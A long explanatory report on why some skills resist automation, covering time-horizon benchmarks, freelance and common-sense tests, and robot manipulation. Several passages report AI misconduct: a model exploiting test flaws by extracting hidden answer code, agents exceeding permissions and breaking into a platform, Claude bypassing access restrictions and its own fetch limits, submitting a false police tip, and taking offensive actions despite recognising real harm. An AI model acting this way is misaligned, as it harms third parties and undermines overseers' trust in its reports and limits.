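Another explanation is that people can't put some of their skills into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and the economist David Autor later called the difficulty this creates for automation **Polanyi's paradox**. People recognize a friend's face without being able to say how, so they can't write the rules down for a computer. For software that follows hand-written rules, this explains Moravec's observations without appealing to evolution, because arithmetic and chess have explicit rules while seeing and grasping do not.

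It also explains why vision stopped being a problem so suddenly. According to a summary by the IEET, a technology think tank, Autor describes two ways around the difficulty. One is to let machines learn from examples of expert judgment, as deep learning does, so nobody has to state the rules. The other is to simplify the surroundings until rules are enough. *The Future of Employment* gives the example of prefabricated buildings. A construction site has an irregular layout and changing weather, but robots can assemble parts of a house in a factory, where everything stays in its place. The order of automation therefore depends partly on how far people are willing to rearrange the work.

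Since machines began learning from examples, unwritten knowledge has been an obstacle mainly where there are few examples to learn from. A plumber's sense of how hard to turn an old valve is unwritten and unrecorded. The same may be true of much that office workers learn on the job. Schaal cites a study in which firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22% from 2023, as one would expect if AI had learned what is in textbooks but not what experienced colleagues know. But firms may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, and neither fact bears on how old a skill is.

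### Simulation and checking

Lee's explanation comes from robotics, where engineers speak of the gap between simulation and reality. To teach a robot to walk, a company can put a simulated robot in a virtual world and reward movements that carry it forward. The startup Figure did this in 2025 and gathered years of simulated practice in a few hours. When it copied what the simulated robot had learned to a real one, the real robot walked without further adjustment.

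The same method works badly for hammering a nail. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned only by trial and error gripped the hammer awkwardly, while one that also learned from human demonstrations held it much more naturally. Walking is easier, according to Brian Machado, a robotics executive quoted by Lee, because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer shifts in the hand, and a simulation has to get all the forces and friction right. If it is slightly off, the robot learns a technique that works only in the simulation. Ropes, balloons and half-full glasses of wine are even harder to simulate.

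The explanations make different predictions about walking and hammering. Animals have walked for hundreds of millions of years, while hammers are a recent invention, even if the hands that hold them are old. Walking is also Erdil's own example of a skill that evolution has nearly perfected. If age made skills hard, walking should be harder than hammering, but robots learned to walk sooner. Walking did take much longer to automate than chess, as a supporter of the evolutionary account can point out, but that doesn't explain why hammering takes longer than walking.

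Lee also applies the idea to reasoning. Go and programming languages have exact rules, so what a model learns in training carries over to real games and programs. In mathematics, a model can attempt a proof any number of times, and Lean automatically checks whether it has succeeded. Language models struggled with basic arithmetic four years before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved.

Fluent language fits this explanation poorly. No simulator can test whether a condolence letter is good, yet chatbots wrote acceptable ones by 2022 because people had written so many for them to learn from. Data and simulation both seem to provide a very large amount of useful practice, and AI has so far advanced fastest where at least one of them is easy to get. Evolution may still affect how much practice a skill requires.

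Lee argues that office work also has a gap between simulation and reality, because nearly all of it involves other people, and nobody can simulate clients and colleagues accurately. He therefore does not expect AI to cause massive disruption in professions other than programming in 2027 or 2028. He also points out that programmers have not lost their jobs in large numbers. But programming is his example of work with almost no such gap, so programmers must have kept their jobs for some other reason, which may also apply to lawyers. Models are also trained on an enormous amount of correspondence between people, which could partly make up for the lack of an accurate simulation.

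Writing the argument for a legal appeal would be a good test of these explanations. The skill is recent and lawyers vary widely in how well they do it, so the evolutionary account implies that AI should master it early. The data explanation implies the same, because courts publish huge numbers of opinions. But much of what a good advocate knows about judges is unwritten, and no machine can quickly check whether an argument would win, so the other two explanations imply that AI should master it late. The slow change Lee sees in law slightly favors those two, though change would also be slow if law firms were cautious, even if the models were already excellent. A cleaner test would have judges compare briefs by AI and by leading lawyers without knowing which were which.

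AI researchers can often test whether a change makes training cheaper, but they can't so easily test whether a line of work is worth a year's effort. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Lee and Yudkowsky agree about why AI succeeded at mathematics but draw opposite conclusions about the next few years, because Lee is thinking of lawyers and salespeople, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI laboratories.

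## Long-horizon agency

AI laboratories and law firms both depend on people who can carry a project through to the end. To do the same, an agent (an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser) has to at least plan, keep track of what it has done, notice when something has gone wrong, recover, and know when to stop and ask. It can fail at any of these. When Claude got stuck in Mount Moon for 48 hours, it may have planned a bad route, forgotten which tunnels it had tried, or not noticed that it was going in circles. A bigger memory would have helped only if forgetting was the problem.

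Running a small business requires all five. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. They had to email suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a small daily fee, each of which was simple on its own. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than a human tester, but every model had runs that collapsed. Sometimes an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and never recovered. One decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The collapses had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up, which suggests that agents had more trouble recovering from errors than remembering.

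Anthropic let Claude run a real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an employee questioned a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. By December 2025, newer models and stricter procedures had largely ended the losses. The procedures, such as having Claude check costs before quoting a price, in effect supplied some of the judgment it lacked.

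AI models have quickly become better at stopping when they should, at least on one test. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards of the released product, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But the skill also includes asking the question that lets the work continue, as a good employee does.

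### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of agency is the **time horizon**, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

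Based on the typical steepness in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), an agent's odds of failure are roughly (*t*/*h*)^0.87, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's horizon. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a 10-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about 65% of 5-hour tasks and 35% of 20-hour tasks.

A 10-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. This horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an employee for a day, because METR's human testers come to each task with little background, like new hires, and someone who already knows the project would need less time.

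*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of 228 tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Even people close to the work have underestimated this pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her January forecasts for software much too conservative.

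The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) notes that none takes more than 30 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours based on these tasks to be unreliable.

Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

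Two outside analyses tested the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. But the best model already had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, so this doesn't explain the growth since then.

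Progress also varies by field. In July 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for computer use, meaning operating ordinary programs by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. But computer-use horizons were doubling at a similar rate, so they were only about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, a fiftyfold improvement would take more than nine years.

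The short horizons for computer use were not mainly a failure of agency. OSWorld, which introduced one of the tests METR used, reported that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Computer use has since improved a great deal, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0.

### Reliability over many steps

For most work, a 50% success rate is far too low. If a single mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

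The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, an agent has a half-life. It succeeds at 50% of tasks whose length equals its half-life and 25% of tasks twice that length. The 99% horizon is then ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/70, of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, Ord calculates, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. At the faster rate since 2023, the delay would be a little over two years.

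This calculation assumes that the agent cannot undo a mistake. Suppose the agent in the 100-step example notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then leaves a lasting mistake, and the success rate rises from 37% to 90%. This works only when mistakes are visible and reversible, as when a program crashes and the agent can rerun it, but not when the agent has sent a client the wrong email.

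METR's data do depart from a constant half-life. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a correction by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve with one more parameter. The success rate becomes 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*h*)^*k*. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is lower, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. It hardly changed as models improved over the years. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curves give these success rates:

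| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If people and an agent had the same horizon, people would complete a four-week project about three times as often as the agent. Ord suspects that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he points out that a mix of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

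METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures were random slips, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results over six attempts. The model probably lacked abilities that some tasks required, and making it more careful would not have supplied them.

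The high-reliability figures are even less certain. With *k* at 0.6, a 16-hour horizon shrinks to about 50 seconds at 99%. With the human value, it shrinks to less than a second, which is absurdly short for a competent person doing a simple task. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

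### Freelance projects and professional documents

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people were paid to do. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI gathered 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 each. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

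At launch, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

The agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically, so the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to open the files and review them as a demanding client would. This improved the results, but the remaining failures were often easy for a person to see. For example, when asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and an attractive picture it had made with an image generator.

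Agents, however, did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, and perhaps slightly better. They could produce in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Length predicts difficulty well in software, where METR measures it, but not across remote work in general. The name "long-horizon agency" may therefore be misleading for many remote jobs, where the obstacle is a particular skill that may be needed in the first ten minutes.

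Models look much better on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. They produce documents and other professional work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and experts from the same occupation compare each one with a professional's version without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 did so in 71%.

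Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals, and their results came only weeks apart, so the difference between 2.5% and nearly half must come largely from the tasks. GDPval tasks include the background material and require a single, mostly written product. Freelance projects require specialized programs for 3D modeling, audio or video, and one bad component can make the whole project unacceptable. But even a freelance project is simpler than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. In an architect's job, for example, the client may change the brief halfway through.

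### Software rewrites and the role of checking

Some software projects of 2026 look far more impressive than these results. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

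This doesn't mean that agents have a time horizon of years. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. A rewrite can also be split into parts, although the parts have to work together at the end. Engineers also supervised both projects and could step in when an agent went wrong.

A rewrite is also unusually easy to check. The new program should behave like the old one, so an agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. A compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many mistakes within seconds. The agent is then like the one in the 100-step example that repairs most of its mistakes. The old program also provides much of the plan, so a successful rewrite is better evidence that an agent can recover from mistakes than that it can plan.

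METR's latest work supports the idea that checking matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

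Data from inside AI companies point the same way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons it extrapolates from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because employees who know a project work faster than METR's testers, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. That could plausibly explain a severalfold gap, but a 33-fold one is harder to explain.

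But a checkable goal is not enough. Anyone can read a vending machine's bank balance, yet the agents of early 2025 still went off course. A falling balance shows that something went wrong, perhaps weeks earlier, but not what. METR scores all the tasks in its earlier set automatically, and success still falls as tasks get longer. Agents benefit most from checks that show what to fix and that they can run themselves soon after each step.

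An agent also has to be able to carry out the check. Anyone who can use the right program can compare a floor plan's dimensions with the client's measurements, but agents are still poor at using such programs. The opposite danger is that a model that can see how the scoring works may satisfy the test without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows.

Ease of checking therefore explains much of the difference between the rewrites and the freelance projects, but perception and skill with particular tools explain some of it. Companies can make work easier to check by writing procedures or tests, as Anthropic did with its shop. This is harder when a client doesn't know what they want until they see it.

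### How much faster and cheaper agents are

In April 2025, Erdil argued that AI's advantage in speed and cost shrinks as tasks become more agentic. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He attributed the shrinking advantage to Moravec's paradox, since the tasks left for AI to learn are increasingly ones the brain does efficiently. Agents also have to generate a lot of reasoning before each action, which takes time and computing power.

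Erdil concluded from this that automating all remote work will at first need at least as much computation as the brains of the people who do it now. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, all of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of only about four million brains. His twenty-year estimate for remote work depends partly on how long it would take to build enough chips.

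The figures for speed have held up well. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GitHub's rewrite took three and a half months instead of one or two years, roughly three to seven times faster. But agents also get faster at any given task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scores higher. This does not contradict Erdil's claim, which is about tasks that AI has only just learned to do, but a small advantage today may become a large one a few model generations later.

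Prices are harder to compare because buyers also pay for failures. The Center for AI Safety limited spending on each freelance project to $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $600 the average project was worth. The same calculation gives $600 for Opus 4.8. The true costs are lower because many projects finished below the limit, but these figures leave out the time a client would spend checking about six of Fable 5's projects to find an acceptable one. Clients can't yet delegate this checking to AI. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did.

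Agents are much cheaper where software can do most of the checking. GitHub's engineer put the AI bill for the rewrite at about $120,000. If the rewrite would once have taken five engineers one to two years, at $200,000 a year each, they would have cost between $1 million and $2 million. The $120,000 does not include the pay of the people who supervised the work, but even with several salaries added, the rewrite probably cost well under half what it would have without AI.

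## Robust common sense

Common sense involves thinking of relevant facts without being asked about them. An agent can keep a project going for weeks and still fail at this. Suppose an AI organizes an office move and keeps track of every quote and invoice, but books the vans for Christmas morning, which no colleague would do. Its agency was adequate, since its planning and memory worked. It also knew that most people don't work on Christmas Day and would have said so if asked, but it didn't consider this when it booked the vans.

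Three kinds of common sense matter for work. **Everyday physics** covers what falls, spills, melts or fits through a door. **Other people's intentions** covers what someone wants, knows or will probably do next. **Unstated limits** are things an instruction rules out without mentioning them. For example, a house-sitter asked to empty the fridge should know to leave the insulin in it.

### How models beat the Winograd schemas

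The best-known test of common sense uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. The computer scientist Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if you change "feared" to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so to tell who "they" are, a reader has to know that councils worry about public order and don't like giving permits to people who advocate violence.

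A pair of sentences like this is a **Winograd schema**. In 2011, Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed a collection of them as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. A program can get through a conversation by joking or changing the subject, but a schema has one right answer.

For several years programs did little better than guessing. By 2019, the best language models got more than 90% right. Critics, including some researchers who had promoted the test, thought these scores were weak evidence of common sense. Many of the sentences had been on the internet for years, so they could have been in the models' training data. Models could also use word associations. "Advocated violence" probably appears near "demonstrators" more often than near "councilmen", so a model could answer correctly even if it had learned nothing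 about permits. WinoGrande, a much larger test from 2019, filtered out problems that could be solved using such associations. The best models of the time scored below 80% on it, compared with 94% for people, though later models have narrowed that gap.

A schema also shows the reader exactly where common sense is needed, whereas the AI that booked the vans had to identify the problem with the date without being prompted.

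### Trick questions and children's puzzles

Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a newer test of common sense, with 213 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with six options. In one question, someone spends three minutes adding ice cubes to a frying pan while an egg fries, and the model must say how many whole cubes are in the pan. The question includes numbers that could be used for arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice has melted. In 2024, the news site Freethink reported that models failed to recognize that things fall off a plate if nothing holds them there, and were poor at judging how long things take.

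The best models and ordinary people are roughly level on SimpleBench. By September 8, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), while the human baseline is 83.7%. That gap is within the baseline's margin of error, which is about five percentage points either way because only nine people took the test, answering 25 questions each. The introduction on SimpleBench's own website, which still puts people ahead of every model and Claude Fable first among models at 81.9%, is out of date.

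The models get some help from the standard prompt, which includes the instruction to "always pick the most realistic answer". This is a hint that the obvious calculation may be wrong, and an office worker gets no such hint before each email.

AI models were still clearly weak at basic vision at the start of 2026. BabyVision, a benchmark from that January, uses tasks that small children can do, such as following one line through a tangle. Adults scored about 94%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 50% and did worse than six-year-olds. Developers have released several generations of models since, so the score is a poor guide to what AI can see now. But poor vision may instead explain some apparent lapses of common sense. When GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen 3D model of a bathroom in the freelance test, it may not have seen that anything was wrong.

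### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether AI can work out what nobody has stated. Chollet (2026) introduced it as a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to experiment to work out the rules and the goal. The games use no language and require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as what an object is. People could solve all of them, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. The scores had barely changed by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

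By mid-September, GPT-6 Astra had beaten the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. The two setups differed mainly in what the model could remember, so much of the shortfall at 62.7% was probably due to limited memory.

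Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

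But the games follow fixed rules, and a wrong move harms nobody. A new employee has to learn an office's unwritten rules without trying every possible action to see what happens.

### Claude on live websites

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. Claude filled it in, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and adding that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

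According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

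This looks like a lack of common sense about an unstated limit. A human tester with the same instructions would have realized that detectives read the form and that a false tip wastes their time, which arguably makes submitting one destructive. The website contained no description of a suspect to match, which suggests that Claude was producing text that suited the form, with no plan to deceive anyone. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the case is weak evidence about what the strongest models would do.

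Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behavior besides the false tip, and these look more like a lack of restraint. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used URL shorteners, which give web addresses shorter aliases, to get past limits in its own tool for fetching pages. To get around a limit, a model has to recognize that something is in the way, but it also needs common sense to tell a deliberate restriction from a technical fault. It might confuse the two, as a person might force a locked door thinking it was stuck.

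An experiment that Anthropic described in September separates the two explanations better. After Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic rewrote parts of one transcript to add stronger signs that the model was acting in the real world. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still took offensive actions. It understood the situation but lacked restraint. The same method would work for the police form. Researchers could ask the model who reads such tips and what happens next, then see whether it still submits one.

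The distinction matters for automation because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. A company can deal with poor restraint by blocking an agent's access or training it to respect explicit limits. GPT-6 Astra's clean record on OpenAI's permissions test suggests that restraint can improve quickly. Unstated limits are harder to deal with because nobody can list them all. After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That prevents both kinds of failure, but few companies could run an office without internet access.

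### A separate skill or a name for what is left

Erdil treats common sense as a separate skill, and results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support this view. In May 2026, one OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, while another, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43% on the benchmark's games, which ordinary people could solve. Progress in mathematics had evidently not produced the ability to work out unstated rules. But the gap closed about six months after the benchmark appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI acquires this skill late.

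The rival view is that "common sense" is just a name for whatever AI still gets wrong. ARC Prize says its test series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence, and it makes harder tests as models improve. If researchers build a test from tasks that people pass and current models fail, it will show a gap when they publish it. Arvind Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox, that the choice of tasks creates much of the pattern, applies here too. When models pass, researchers build a new test around another failure, and common sense looks as far off as before.

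On this view, common sense can't be a separate bottleneck, because no single ability is missing. The failures would still delay automation, since an employer whose agent books vans for Christmas morning doesn't care whether that mistake and the false tip have a common cause. But many unrelated mistakes would probably become rarer gradually, whereas a single missing skill might arrive abruptly, as Barnett thinks agency could. An employer would want to know how rare the mistakes had become.

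Current benchmarks are too small to measure very low error rates. A perfect score on SimpleBench's 213 questions would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model gets fewer than about 1.4% of such questions wrong. At a 1.4% error rate, an agent that made 50 everyday judgments a day would make three or four mistakes in a working week. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, a model would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake.

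The second view fits everyday physics better, at least on written problems, because the best models now do about as well as people on tests that include it. There is a stronger case for treating unstated limits as a separate skill that AI may automate late. They vary between workplaces, people rarely write them down, and neither SimpleBench nor ARC-AGI-3 provides much evidence about them.

Tests on real jobs could help settle the matter if researchers sorted the failures by cause. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. This is evidence that models still lack something in November 2026, but it could be common sense, memory or skill with a particular program.

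### Whether common sense needs a body

Some researchers think AI cannot have real common sense without a body. They argue that words get their meaning from contact with the world, and that a mind has to interact with real objects to understand how they behave. Others, such as Yann LeCun, think a simulated world could be enough.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that intelligence doesn't require a body. (This is Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California, not Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.) Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Language models already predict text very well without a body. The other three, they argue, need **grounding**, a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, which a computer can provide.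 For example, an agent can learn about cause and effect by deleting a file and then finding it gone. They imagine an agent that earns money online by selling code fixes and small programs, with a human helper to transfer payments and pass identity checks.

Ma and Narayanan's argument reasonably supports the claim that remote work doesn't require a body, but it offers much less support for the same claim about physical work. They concede that physical intuition may require a body and reply that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. But their definition of intelligence leaves out physical intuition, so this reply doesn't show that AI without a body could do jobs like plumbing. They also expect intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

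SimpleBench gives some support to both sides. Models without bodies have matched people on written questions about melting ice and falling objects, so a body isn't necessary for that much everyday physics. But the models learned it largely from text by people with bodies, who write down only part of what they know about objects. A language model can explain that a paper cup crumples if you squeeze it too hard, but a robot running on that model still has to sense by touch when to stop.

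## Physical manipulation

Robots are still much worse at controlling how hard they squeeze, which they must do to hold a paper cup without crushing it, than at moving fast. In August 2026, a robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). No human has run the distance in under 9.5 seconds, and the fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20. But Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at the same games struggled to hammer nails.

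### Why handling objects is harder than running

A robot that handles an object has to predict how the object will respond as well as what its own body will do, as Lee's comparison of walking with hammering suggests. It often can't see what it needs to know to make these predictions.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult". Suppose two rubber fingertips press on the can from opposite sides, each with force *F*. Friction holds the can up only if 2*μF* is at least the can's weight, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between rubber and metal. A full can weighs about 3.7 newtons, so if *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 3.7 newtons. An empty can looks the same but needs less than a twentieth of that force. If condensation halves *μ*, the force needed doubles. If the robot squeezes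 an open can too hard, the can dents. Weight and slipperiness are **hidden states**, facts that affect what happens next but don't show up in a camera image. When a can starts to slip, people sense it through the skin of their fingers and tighten their grip.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson points out that a wooden block can lie on only six sides, while cloth can bunch up in countless ways. To turn a sock inside out, a robot has to pinch the fabric from inside the sock, where the camera can't see the gripper's fingers.

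Hammering a nail also involves speed and large forces. The robot has to hold the hammer firmly and swing it fast, and each blow ends within milliseconds, too quickly for the robot to correct it. If the hammer lands slightly off center, the nail tilts and the next blow has to be different, so a robot that just repeated a perfect memorized swing would still bend nails.

### How a robot model works

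Most leading systems are **vision-language-action models**, which combine image recognition, language processing and movement control. Suppose someone tells a robot to turn a sock inside out. The model receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the current positions of the robot's joints. Its core is a vision-language model that has already learned from text and pictures what a sock is and which end is open. Another part of the network uses this to produce a short run of joint movements, often covering about a second. The motors carry out some or all of the run, the cameras take new images, and the model produces the next run. If the sock slips partway through a run, the robot may not react until the next one begins.

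The model learns to move mainly by imitating people. An operator steers the robot, often by moving a second copy of its arms or wearing a virtual-reality headset, and repeats the task hundreds of times. The model learns to predict what the operator did in each situation. Holson notes that the operator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's hands and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. A robot that learns only by imitation will inherit these limits.

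A robot that has learned from an operator's demonstrations can improve further through trial and error. Developers reward actions that lead to success, so the robot can learn to move faster than the operator did or to recover from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence introduced such a method in November 2025 to improve both success rates and speed. Practice on a real robot is slow, however, because a person or machine has to reset the task after every attempt, for example by putting a sock back.

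Training on a wide range of robot data greatly improves a model's ability to do physical tasks. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence compared two models on household tasks. Both started with knowledge from text and images and then trained on demonstrations of the tasks, but only one had also learned from a large and varied collection of other robot data. That model succeeded 52% of the time, while the other never succeeded.

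### A hundred thousand years of data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that nobody has enough robot data to repeat the success of language models. In *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), an interview in The Robot Report, he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text on the internet, which is roughly what language models learn from. Robots have nothing close to that much experience, and Goldberg expects them to need even more than language models do, because acting in the physical world is more complex than producing text.

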